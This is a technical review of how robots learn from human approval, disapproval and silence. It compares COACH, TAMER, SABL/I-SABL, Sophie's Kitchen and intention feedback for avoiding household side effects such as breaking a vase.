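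COACH also differs from a penalty function in how it handles the relieved owner, who approves when a robot that used to smash glasses only knocks over a plant. Suppose smashing a glass is worth −10 to the owner, knocking over a plant −4 and a clean route 0. While the robot smashes glasses nine times in ten and otherwise hits the plant, its average is −9.4, so hitting the plant scores +5.4 relative to that average. COACH therefore makes the robot hit the plant more often, which is an improvement for now, and relies on the owner to disapprove of it later. Once the robot hits the plant nine times in ten and otherwise takes the clean route, the average is −3.6, so hitting the plant scores only −0.4 and the clean route scores +3.6. The pressure to improve then comes mostly from praise for the clean route, and if the owner has stopped paying attention by then, the robot keeps hitting the plant.

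### COACH and TAMER on a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the paper's researchers, used a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. Two of them had to be built from simpler ones. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and rewarded the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two composite ones.

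The TAMER robot also forgot behavior it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid reward presses to teach it to stay put when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it for staying with a single press, and it then moved forward. The earlier presses had taught the robot to predict strong praise for staying, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for moving. COACH doesn't have this fault, because any praise makes an action more likely.

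The fault matters more for disapproval. If an owner presses the disapproval key five times when the first vase breaks but, out of fatigue, only once when the next one does, a TAMER robot will learn that breaking vases is less bad than it had predicted. Under COACH, the single press still makes the collision less likely. A penalty function that gives every disapproved action the same fixed penalty also avoids the problem.

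COACH has its own weakness in how it spreads credit backwards. The +1 and −1 buttons on the TurtleBot affected roughly the last second of behaviour, but the +4 button was for rewarding long sequences, and its credit decayed by only 0.01% per step. A movement a minute earlier would still get about 83% of it. If an owner pressed such a button when the cup arrived, a scrape a minute earlier would receive about +3.3, outweighing a −1 given at the time. These figures are calculated from the published settings, not observed, because the TurtleBot had nothing to break.

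A test with one expert trainer and one robot is weak evidence that COACH would suit ordinary owners. COACH also learns a policy rather than a list of what is harmful, so a robot that has learned to take the detour with the cup has no separate penalty for the vase to use when planning a different errand. MacGlashan and colleagues thought COACH could be combined with other sources of reward, but left that for later work.

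### Later work on COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep learning and kept the assumption that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. A trainer who is generous to harmful actions violates that assumption much more seriously than one who is equally generous to every action.

The closest later check of the rule itself is a mathematical analysis by Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They considered feedback given as a reward for the immediate result, as a mark for right or wrong, and as a comparison with recent behaviour. They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor and behaves as if γ were 1. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since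 the attempt began, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

Those proofs assume a consistent trainer, and that assumption is in doubt. The proof for right-or-wrong marks also assumes that the run never ends. If reaching the goal ends the run, positive circuits seem to come back. A robot one step from the goal could step away for a mark of 0, step back for a mark of 1, and repeat this forever. At γ = 0.99, this loop is worth about 50 in discounted feedback, while finishing is worth 1.

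The rules have not been compared thoroughly. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, says it is unclear how COACH compares with versions of TAMER that add a critic or the task's own reward. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) does not compare COACH and TAMER in depth because they assume different kinds of feedback. That is reasonable, but the person choosing a rule usually doesn't know which kind their trainers will give, and the same trainer may give both.

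### What each rule does with a missing disapproval

For a robot with a trustworthy task reward, the penalty function is the simplest protection against positive circuits. With a task reward of −1 per move, the lap round the stool loses at least 4 however much the owner praises it. An engineer who instead adds the raw key presses to the task reward has to choose their weight carefully. At a weight of 1, the lap gains 2 from feedback and loses 4 from moves, but at a weight of 3 it gains 6 from feedback, for a net reward of 2.

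| Learning rule | What it repairs | What it costs | After silence on a harmful move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback only (TAMER) | Later praise can't pay for a disapproved move | The trainer must teach every step | The prediction stays as it was |
| Continuing task (VI-TAMER) | Finishing no longer cuts off praise, and a uniform bonus cancels out | Planning across every state | In Knox and Stone's maze, the prediction moved towards 0 |
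| Comparison with current behaviour (COACH) | A uniform bonus cancels out on average, and weaker praise isn't a punishment | No separate record of what is harmful | The policy stays as it was |
| Penalty function with approval as 0 | Praise can't pay for anything | A reliable task reward | The penalty stays at 0, or falls if silence counts as "safe" |

All four entries in the last column show the same pattern. In the maze, VI-TAMER's program updated its model after every step, whether or not the trainer had pressed a key, so silence could undo an earlier disapproval. With a step size of 0.2 and one feature per move, a prediction of −1 would shrink to about −0.5 after three repeats of the move without feedback. If the owner never objects to the scraped stool, the lap's rewards are +1, +1, +1 and 0, and its value to a far-sighted robot rises from about 50 to about 75.

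These rules interpret differences in feedback in different ways, but they can only work if the feedback differs. Praise alone can create that difference. If an owner approves when the robot takes the detour and gives no feedback when it breaks the vase, TAMER and COACH can learn to prefer the detour at that spot. But if the owner presses the approval key after both, or presses nothing after both, the robot receives the same evidence about both outcomes, and no choice of γ or update rule can distinguish them.

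## Interpreting a trainer's silence

Some owners press a key when the robot does well and otherwise do nothing, while others respond only when it does something wrong. If the robot scrapes a table and gets no signal, the silence is a bad sign from the first kind of owner and a good sign from the second. The learning rules discussed so far treat every trainer's silence alike, by ignoring it or by counting it as zero or as "safe". A robot that took its trainer's habits into account could learn more from silence.

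Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built two learning programs on this idea. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe the programs more fully and add experiments. They define a training strategy by how often the trainer responds to right and wrong actions. A balanced trainer responds to more than half of both. A reward-focused trainer responds to more than half of the right actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones, and a punishment-focused trainer does the reverse. An inactive trainer responds to fewer than half of each.

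Trainer C, one of the three imaginary trainers in the section on measuring praise, was reward-focused. Of that trainer's 50 silences, 45 followed bad moves, so a robot could have inferred most of the missing disapproval from the lack of praise.

### Which strategies people use

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat came in every two seconds from one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. When training was complete, the trainer pressed a button.

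In two studies with volunteers, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, 93 were balanced, six were punishment-focused and three were inactive. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training forums. Many dog trainers prefer to use only rewards, and in the first study people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. On Mechanical Turk, where the researchers did not look for dog trainers, about 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and 11% were reward-focused. Unpaid owners may well give less feedback than these workers did, because the workers earned a bonus if the dog learned at least 90% of the task and the count excludes sessions in which it learned less than half.

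Changing the dog into a robot made little difference. About 14% of the dog sessions and 10% of the robot sessions were reward-focused, a difference that could be due to chance. When the dog yelped after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, but the differences between those conditions were not statistically significant either.

### The probabilities behind SABL and I-SABL

The first program, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), assumes that the trainer has one right action in mind for each situation and misjudges the robot's action with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was right withholds praise with probability μ₊. A trainer who thinks it was wrong withholds punishment with probability μ₋. These three numbers give the probability of every response.

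| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each action is the right one. After a response, it multiplies each probability by the matching entry in the table and rescales them to add up to 1.

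Suppose a rat comes in from the left, each of the dog's four actions has a 25% probability of being right, and the dog runs up. The trainer does nothing. If ε is 5% and the trainer is reward-focused, with μ₊ at 0.1 and μ₋ at 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.14 if running up was right and 0.86 if it was wrong. The probability that running up is right therefore falls to about 5%, and that of each other action rises to about 32%. For a punishment-focused trainer, with the two rates swapped, the probability that running up is right rises to about 67%. For a trainer with equal rates, it stays at 25%, so the silence has no effect in SABL.

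SABL needs to know the strategy in advance. The second program, I-SABL (Inferring-SABL), estimates it during training. It begins with every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ equally likely and alternates between two steps. In one step, it takes its current guess at the right actions and works out how well each possible strategy explains all the feedback so far. In the other, it uses those results to choose a new action for each situation, picking the one with the highest value of

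α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The program calculates the weights α and β from the whole history of feedback. If the trainer seems to withhold praise more often than punishment, β is positive and silence counts in favour of an action. If the trainer seems to withhold punishment more often, β is negative. For the reward-focused trainer in the rat example, one silence would count against an action about 0.6 times as much as an explicit punishment.

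I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can learn anything from a trainer's silence. If praise has already shown which way to run for four of the rat positions, the program can count how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong runs there, and use those rates to interpret silence at the other eight.

### Tests with people and simulated trainers

Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that treated praise as +1 and punishment as −1. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. Of the 126 volunteers, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the right action for all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the program that ignored silence and 19% with the one that counted it as 0.

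That result doesn't show that interpreting silence helps, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and so ignored silence too. It did better because it treated a key press as evidence about which action is right, rather than as a number to average.

The second study did test the interpretation of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL. Of its 43 volunteers, 26 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned all 12 positions in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL, and I-SABL also took fewer steps to teach them all (p = 0.01). I-SABL had no clear advantage in reaching 50% or 75% of the task, probably because it hadn't yet received enough feedback to infer the trainer's strategy.

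The second study favoured I-SABL because most of its volunteers had trained dogs and 62 of its 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. People like the Mechanical Turk workers, who responded to most actions whether right or wrong, would give I-SABL less silence to interpret.

Experiments with simulated trainers show how much the learner's assumption about the trainer's strategy matters. Loftin and colleagues had a learner work out which of 48 squares in a 15 × 15 grid was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle, if any, to avoid. It could learn this only from the trainer's feedback, so the obstacles are a rough stand-in for side effects. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the intended behaviour.

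| What the learner assumed | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| A balanced trainer | 153 | 191 |
| A reward-focused trainer | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| A punishment-focused trainer | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but misinterpreting it usually prevented learning altogether. The simulated trainers never changed strategy, so I-SABL's task was easier than it would be with a person who tires.

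### Silence after a broken vase

SABL infers which single action is right, while a penalty function depends on whether an action is harmful. Nobody seems to have used SABL to learn about side effects, but the same reasoning applies.

Suppose that 50 of a robot's 1,000 actions are harmful. Its trainer praises 90% of the harmless actions, objects to 10% of the harmful ones, and never praises a harmful action or objects to a harmless one. The trainer is then silent after 95 harmless actions and 45 harmful ones. Silence is nine times as likely after a harmful action as after a harmless one, so it raises the probability that an action was harmful from 5% to about 32% (45 of 140).

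Now suppose the trainer tires and praises only 20% of the harmless actions. Silence then follows 760 harmless actions and still 45 harmful ones, so an action followed by silence has a 5.6% chance of being harmful, barely more than the 5% the robot would have assumed without any feedback.

| Trainer | Harmless actions praised | Harmful actions punished | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
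| Mostly praises | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Responds to nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Mostly objects | 20% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Seldom responds | 20% | 10% | 5.6% |

The robot could multiply the full penalty of 10 by the chance of harm. If a praising trainer stays silent after one collision, the penalty would be 3.2, instead of the 0 it would be if silence counted as "safe". That is still below the 4 needed to send the robot round the armchair. A second silent collision would multiply the odds by nine again, raising the chance of harm to 81% and the penalty to 8.1. The robot would then take the detour, although nobody had pressed the disapproval key. A trainer's bias towards praise therefore does much less damage if the robot accounts for it. The calculation assumes that the two silences are independent, which they aren't if the owner was in the kitchen both times.

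Trainers' mistakes weaken these conclusions. Loftin and colleagues estimated from explicit feedback that their volunteers misjudged about 8.5% of actions, and the Mechanical Turk workers who trained the dog or the robot about 3.4%. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that an action was harmful after one silence from the praising trainer falls from 32% to 24%. Even after an explicit objection, the chance is only 50%, because mistaken objections to the 950 harmless actions are as common as correct objections to the 50 harmful ones.

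SABL also uses the same error rate for right and wrong actions, so it can't represent a trainer who praises half of the harmful actions but never objects to a harmless one. A penalty function needs a separate error rate for each kind of action.

Silence can also mean that the trainer is unsure. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) places actions on a scale instead of classing them as right or wrong. The further an action is from the best one, the less likely praise becomes and the more likely punishment becomes. If a trainer praises 90% of the best actions and punishes at most 10% of the worst, then with a typical spread, silence would follow about 10% of the best actions, 41% of actions one step away and 79% of actions two steps away. He, Chen and An tested the method with 40 people, who trained a dog to guess which of six points a rat would run to,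 and report that it outperformed I-SABL. The same scale could represent severity, so that a vase broken on carpet draws silence more often than a clean delivery but less often than a vase broken on a hard floor.

### What Pac-Man teachers meant by silence

A simpler approach is to give every trainer's silence the same fixed meaning. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested this with 26 volunteers. They watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every action to give them time to judge it, but the volunteers were still silent 30% of the time on average.

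Cederborg and colleagues fed the judgments to Advise, a method that Griffith and colleagues had tested with a simulated trainer. They assumed judgments were correct 70% of the time, so one approval gave an action a 70% chance of being good and one disapproval gave it a 30% chance. The learner combined these estimates with what it learned from the game's score. For each set of judgments, they measured the learner's average score over 1,000 games.

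The volunteers first judged videos without being told what silence meant. The researchers then divided them into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Both groups then judged the same games again, mirrored left to right so they looked new.

| Source of the judgments | First test board | Second test board |
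|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which used only one winning strategy and marked other good ones as wrong. Telling people that silence meant "no mistake" removed most of that advantage. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because the other group judged just as many videos and its scores barely fell. One possible reason is that the instructions also asked the "no mistake" group to press the bad key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so people may have marked acceptable moves as bad. The published margins of error treat 30 learning runs on each person's judgments as independent samples, which makes the results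 look more precise than a sample of 26 people allows.

Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the program interpreted silence instead of varying the instructions. Learners scored better when the program counted silence as approval than as disapproval, even with the group that had learned to use silence for poor moves. People may usually intend silence as approval. Alternatively, counting silence as approval may have helped because the Pac-Man in the videos played much better than chance. A learner that got "good" for every action also did better than one that got "bad" for every action. The researchers say they would need other tasks, with different mixes of good and bad actions, to tell which explanation is right.

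A household robot would run into the same problem, because most of its moves are harmless. In Pac-Man, the player lost 500 points whenever a ghost caught him, so the score could correct a fatal move that the program had wrongly marked as good. The household robot's task reward can't correct a move that breaks a vase.

### When the trainer didn't see it

SABL assumes that the trainer saw every action. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) point out in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* that a robot working for long periods is unlikely to be supervised continuously, and they extend policy shaping to allow for this.

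If the praising trainer from the vase example watches only half of the robot's actions, silence follows 55% of harmless actions and 95% of harmful ones, and the chance that an action met with silence was harmful drops from 32% to about 8%. A robot that can tell when its trainer is watching could ignore silences after unwatched actions, and the chance would stay at 32% for the rest. A camera that tracks where the trainer is looking would help, although a trainer can face the robot while thinking about something else.

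### When the trainer's habits change

Loftin and colleagues compared the two halves of each session and found that the trainer kept the same strategy in 122 of the 144 sessions in their first study. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) highlight the most common change, from reward-focused to balanced. It occurred in ten of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused, possibly because the trainers wanted to preserve good behaviour once the dog had learned it. One participant described ignoring early mistakes because the dog was new to the task and punishing later ones because it should have known better by then, so that trainer's silence after an action meant something different at the end of the session.

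These sessions provide little evidence about fatigue. The average session lasted four minutes or less, and the researchers used only sessions that the trainer marked as complete. In the first study, 55 of the 126 volunteers never completed a session, and some of them may have been the people whose attention faded fastest.

A robot that models its trainer only early in training will misinterpret silence later. Suppose the robot learns the praising trainer's habits while the trainer is fresh, then enters the bedroom for the first time when the trainer is praising only 20% of harmless moves. If the bedroom rug is harmless, there is a 64% chance that the trainer will stay silent the first two times the robot crosses it. After those two silences, the robot will calculate an 81% chance that crossing the rug is harmful. It would learn to avoid harmless parts of the house because it reached them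 late.

I-SABL would correct this slowly because it gives old and new feedback equal weight. After 500 moves with a fresh trainer and 100 with a tired one, the pooled praise rate for harmless moves would be about 78%. The robot would estimate about an 18% chance that a move met with silence was harmful, when the true chance is 5.6%.

No published method appears to let the rates at which trainers withhold praise and punishment vary over a session. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow strategies to change, and He and colleagues' method also keeps the rates fixed. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) suggest inferring what kind of feedback a trainer is giving and adapting to it online, but leave this for future work.

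Two methods allow for changing standards, but both need the person to give a score, so neither helps when the person gives nothing. *Pref-GUIDE* hypothesises that people reward a learner for trying at first and expect results later. It finds that scores for clips of similar behaviour don't match well in the longer tasks, though careless scoring could also cause this. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses finer rating categories for poor behaviour early in training, when most behaviour is poor.

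A simple fix would be to estimate the rates from recent moves only. This should work well for praise because most moves are harmless. Over 50 moves, the praising trainer would give about 43 approvals while fresh and about 10 when tired, so the robot would detect the change quickly. The rate of withheld punishment is harder to track because harmful moves are rare, but changes in it hardly matter for this trainer. Silence already follows 90% of harmful moves, and would follow 100% if the trainer stopped objecting altogether.

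For a trainer who mostly objects, the rate of withheld punishment matters most. While this trainer is paying attention, the chance of harm after silence is only about 0.7%. If the trainer stops objecting, that chance goes back to around 5%, and the robot gets almost no warning. When 5% of moves are harmful and the trainer objects to 90% of those, the chance of 50 moves in a row without an objection is still 10%. When the robot has improved and only 1% of its moves are harmful, that chance is 64%. A long silence could therefore mean that the robot has stopped breaking things or that the trainer has stopped watching. Counting key presses cannot distinguish the two, but staging a collision can, because a trainer who is still watching will usually object.

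## Getting trainers to express disapproval

When trainers readily express disapproval, a robot has less silence to interpret. After watching people teach Sophie, the simulated cook, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed letting trainers send guidance as well as feedback, and having the robot reveal more of its learning process and respond to errors. Any of these changes might make criticism easier to give or more visibly useful. However, the researchers mainly wanted to speed up learning, and that is mostly what they measured.

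### Taking back the last action

Thomaz implemented the robot's response to errors as a behaviour called UNDO. She reasoned that praise means only that the last action was good, while criticism means both that the action was bad and that the robot should now put things right. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also treat criticism as a comment on both what the robot did and what it should do next.

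If the trainer's message after an action is below −0.25 and the action has an opposite, Sophie does the opposite next. She turns back if she has just turned, and puts down whatever she has just picked up. Using one object on another has no opposite, so after that she chooses her next action as usual. The criticism still lowers the value the program stores for the action, but now the trainer also sees a reaction.

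Because of the threshold, a trainer who drags the mouse down only to −0.2 sees no reaction, yet people who soften their criticism may most need to see that it has an effect. Giving trainers two keys, worth +1 and −1, avoids this problem.

Thomaz tested UNDO with 97 people who played the kitchen game online. Some taught the ordinary Sophie and the others taught a version with UNDO. Participants pressed a button when they thought Sophie could bake the cake alone.

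| Average per trainer | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with UNDO | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failures before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in the whole session | 256 | 224 | 12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% |

The fall in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The other four results were statistically significant, with p at 0.01 or below. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and give half the p-value of the usual two-tailed test. The four results would still be significant with a two-tailed test.

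None of the five measures shows whether people criticised Sophie more. Some trainers must have criticised her, because UNDO does nothing without a message below −0.25, but the gains could have occurred without any change in the trainers' behaviour. If the trainer scolds the ordinary Sophie for turning towards the oven with the eggs in her hands, she may still put them in, which ends the attempt, whereas with UNDO the same scolding makes her turn back.

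The share of negative messages also would not have shown whether a visible reaction makes people more willing to object. Sophie failed about 2.7 times per 100 actions without UNDO and 1.9 times with it, so trainers had less to criticise when it was available. To test for that effect, a researcher would have to program both versions of the robot to make the same mistakes and compare how many of those mistakes drew disapproval.

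MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing the 2008 article that brought together Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiments, writes that UNDO helped participants feel that the robot wasn't ignoring their negative rewards, but gives no figures. If this is right, UNDO gives trainers less reason to stop criticizing the robot, but feeling that the robot responds doesn't necessarily make people criticize it more often.

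### When the damage has no opposite

UNDO reverses the robot's action but not its effect. If a household robot knocked over a vase and its trainer scolded it, the robot would take one step back, but the vase would still be broken. Reversing can also make things worse. A robot vacuum that had run over animal faeces would spread them further by going back the way it came.

UNDO works better for harm that the robot can reverse, such as blocking a doorway or moving a chair the owner wants left alone. After an action with no opposite, such as pouring water over a laptop, the robot would carry on as usual. An owner who had seen it undo smaller mistakes might then conclude that it hadn't noticed the scolding.

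Other problems follow from the rule, though Thomaz doesn't report looking for them. If an annoyed owner scolds the robot again once it has started to back away, the program treats the retreat as the mistake and reverses it, sending the robot forward again. A designer could make the robot ignore criticism during a retreat, but then it would also ignore an owner who objected to the retreat.

Once people see that the disapproval key makes the robot back up, they may use it to steer. An owner might press it because the robot is standing in front of the television, and a penalty function would record a harmless move as a severe side effect. These presses would also raise the share of negative feedback, which would look like success in a log that only counted key presses. A separate "back up" button would avoid this confusion, and the disapproval key could still trigger a reversal when there is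 something to reverse.

Praising a robot for backing away from a mistake causes a problem if the robot treats feedback as reward. If the owner gives −1 when the robot bumps a chair and then presses the approval key twice because it backed away, the two moves together earn +1. A far-sighted learner could then repeat them indefinitely. A penalty function that counts approval as zero avoids this.

Leonardo, the physical robot in Thomaz's thesis, responds to criticism differently. After demonstrating a task it has learned, it leans forward with its ears up and waits. If the person says "Not quite", it nods, expects the person to lead it through the missing steps, and stores the completed run as a new example of the task. The criticism has an immediate effect, but the method suits unfinished tasks better than damaging mistakes, since further steps can't repair something like a broken vase. Thomaz's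 evaluation with human trainers covered only UNDO in the kitchen game, so it doesn't show whether people criticise Leonardo more readily than a robot that only records the criticism.

Leonardo also acknowledges criticism by looking sad for two or three seconds. A robot could do that after any kind of damage, but the display might make people less willing to scold it. The yelping dog may have had this effect on Loftin and colleagues' trainers, though the difference could be due to chance.

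### A separate channel for encouragement

The kitchen researchers suspected that some of the early praise for Sophie was general encouragement. In a later version of the game, trainers could direct a reward at Sophie instead of at the environment. According to MacQuarrie's summary, this "evened out" the positive and negative rewards. The summary reports no change in this balance for any other version of the game. The result supports the idea that encouragement caused part of the skew, but only weakly, because the summary gives no sample size or effect size.

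A separate channel for encouragement can even out the balance of approval and disapproval in two ways. Suppose a trainer gives 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, and 40 of the approvals are really encouragement. If those 40 move to the new channel, 30 of each remain, but the trainer hasn't objected to anything new. Alternatively, a trainer who has another way to be kind to the robot may feel freer to criticise its actions, and disapprovals could rise to 70. Only the second case gives the robot more disapproval from which to learn a penalty.

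Moving encouragement to a separate channel can still help. In the earlier example of 50 harmful moves, the trainer objected to an average of 12.5 and approved 20 by mistake. A robot that ignored silence learned a penalty of about 3.8, just short of the 4 needed to send it round the armchair. If half of the mistaken approvals were encouragement and went to the other channel, the penalty would be 12.5 × 10 / 22.5, or about 5.6, and the robot would take the detour. If the robot counted silence as "safe", the penalty would stay at 2.5, because silence would count the same as approval.

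The channel also makes silence a weaker sign of harm for a robot that interprets it. The praising trainer in the previous section approved 90% of harmless moves, so silence raised the chance that a move was harmful from 5% to 32%. If a third of that praise went to the encouragement channel, the trainer would approve only 60% of harmless moves. In 1,000 moves, silence would then follow 380 harmless moves and 45 harmful ones, and the chance of harm after silence would be about 11%. A program that used both methods should therefore re-estimate the trainer's habits after adding the channel.

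### A separate channel for guidance

Most trainers in the first kitchen experiment had also used rewards as hints, for example by rewarding an empty bowl so that Sophie would pick it up. Thomaz added a separate control for these hints. Trainers still sent feedback by dragging the mouse with the left button, but they could now right-click an object to mark it with a yellow square. Sophie paused before each action. If the trainer had marked an object, she chose at random among the actions that involved it, and otherwise she chose by the values she had learned.

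People with no training in robotics understood and used the new control. MacQuarrie reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task than when trainers could give only feedback. Thomaz also found fewer failed attempts and an earlier first success. One would expect the remaining feedback to be less positive, because it should no longer include praise for empty bowls, but these results measure only learning speed and can't show whether that happened.

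An owner might naturally point to a fragile vase to warn a household robot about it, but under Sophie's rule, this guidance would lead the robot to choose an action that involves the vase. The robot would need a second kind of mark that means "keep away from this". That mark would be close to a penalty, and the owner could place it before anything broke.

Successful guidance can also keep a trainer from giving a penalty the robot needs. Suppose the owner guides the robot round the armchair every evening for a week. The vase never breaks, so nobody presses the disapproval key and the penalty for breaking it stays at zero. On the eighth evening the owner is out. The robot scores the short route at −6 and the detour at −10, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase. The program could treat guidance away from a planned move as weak evidence against that move, but the owner may have had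 other reasons for preferring the detour, so it is safer to let the trainer judge the plan directly.

### Showing uncertainty with gaze

Trainers can only judge a plan they can see. The MIT Media Lab project page *Sophie's Kitchen* recommends making the robot's intentions visible, for instance through its gaze.

Thomaz tested this in another online version of the game. Before acting, Sophie found all the actions whose learned values were close to the highest and looked at the object involved in each for one second, so she looked around longer when she had more options. The comparison group could also give feedback and guidance, but their Sophie waited the same length of time before every action.

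Thomaz grouped the guidance by how many equally valued options Sophie had, out of at most five. Sophie had three options or fewer for 85% of the guidance without gaze and 79% with gaze. She had three or more for 36% without gaze and 48% with gaze. Both groups include moments with exactly three options, but subtracting each share from 100% gives groups that don't overlap. Guidance given when Sophie had one or two options made up 64% of the total without gaze and 52% with gaze, while guidance given when she had four or five made up 15% without gaze and 21% with gaze.

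People therefore gave more of their guidance when Sophie needed it, although the evidence is modest. The reported test implies 53 players, and the rise would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-tailed test. Sophie also looked longer when uncertain, which gave trainers more time to respond and may explain part of the change. The comparison covers only the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show whether people became more critical.

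Gaze of this kind would do little to protect the vase. The robot looks around when its options seem nearly equal, but a robot that knows nothing about side effects would rate the short route clearly better, so it wouldn't look around. Sophie also looked at the objects she was about to use, so a household robot with the same rule would look at the cup or the table while it drove into the vase. The owner would see a robot that seemed to know what it was doing, and might relax just before the collision.

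### Gaze on a physical robot

Thomaz's thesis also describes an experiment in which 21 people taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. She analysed 18 of the sessions, nine in each of two conditions. In one condition, Leonardo looked where people pointed, shrugged when confused and glanced around between actions. In the other, it looked at a button only just before pressing or pointing to it, and answered direct questions with a nod or a shake of the head.

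Users of the expressive robot finished in 105 seconds on average and users of the less expressive one in 176, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Users asked the less expressive robot to point to a button 6.9 times on average to check what it had learned, but asked the expressive one only 1.4 times (p = 0.015). When people pointed to the blue button and saw Leonardo still looking at the red one, they quickly named the red one instead.

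In sessions with at least two errors, the gap was much larger, at 112 seconds against 293. The published averages imply that this comparison rests on six people in one group and four in the other. The number of errors may have depended on the robot's behaviour, so the two subgroups might not be comparable. With one error or none, the expressive robot's users took slightly longer, 90 seconds against 82.

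The experiment is good evidence that people notice a physical robot's mistakes sooner when they can see where its attention is. But they responded by repairing the mistake, and had no key for expressing disapproval. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) argues from this and other work that people constantly read a robot's cues and adapt their teaching to them. She adds that physical robots often score higher than animated characters on engagement and social influence. A robot's reaction to criticism may therefore affect its owner more strongly than Sophie's reactions affected online players, but it could make the owner more or less willing to criticise.

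### Objecting before anything breaks

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, let trainers disapprove of something the robot has not yet done. They compare this to shouting at a child who has done nothing wrong yet but is walking towards a dangerous street. Their two-wheeled robot, Nexi, learns through TAMER. While it carries out one action, it says the name of the next, such as "left". The trainer has four buttons, two for judging what the robot has done and two for judging what it plans to do.

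When a trainer judges a plan, the program stores the planned action with the state in which the robot expects to take it. It then trains one model on both these examples and judgments of past actions. The robot can therefore learn to avoid a disaster without causing one, which it can't do with UNDO.

In the cup example, the robot would announce its third move while making the second. If the owner disapproves and the robot adds a penalty of 10 to the 4 moves left on the short route, the total is 14. Even if the robot has to go back two moves to the kitchen to start the ten-move detour, that totals only 12, so it turns back. With a mild penalty of 5, the rest of the short route would total 9 and the robot would carry on into the vase, although the same penalty would have sent it round the armchair if the owner had disapproved before it left the kitchen. Announcing the whole route in the kitchen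 would avoid this.

The word "left" may not be a clear enough warning, since the owner has to work out that the robot is heading for the vase. A line projected on the floor to show the robot's path would make the danger easier to see. The robot must also move slowly enough for the owner to respond, which rules out the method for Knox and Stone's simulated car but not for a household robot.

Knox and colleagues demonstrated that their system worked by teaching the physical Nexi to face its trainer and keep its distance, and a simulated version to follow or avoid a person. They planned experiments with and without judgments of intentions, which would show whether trainers object more often when an objection can still prevent the harm. They plausibly do, since objecting before a robot hits a vase has a clear purpose. But an owner who isn't watching will miss the robot's announcement of what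 it intends to do.

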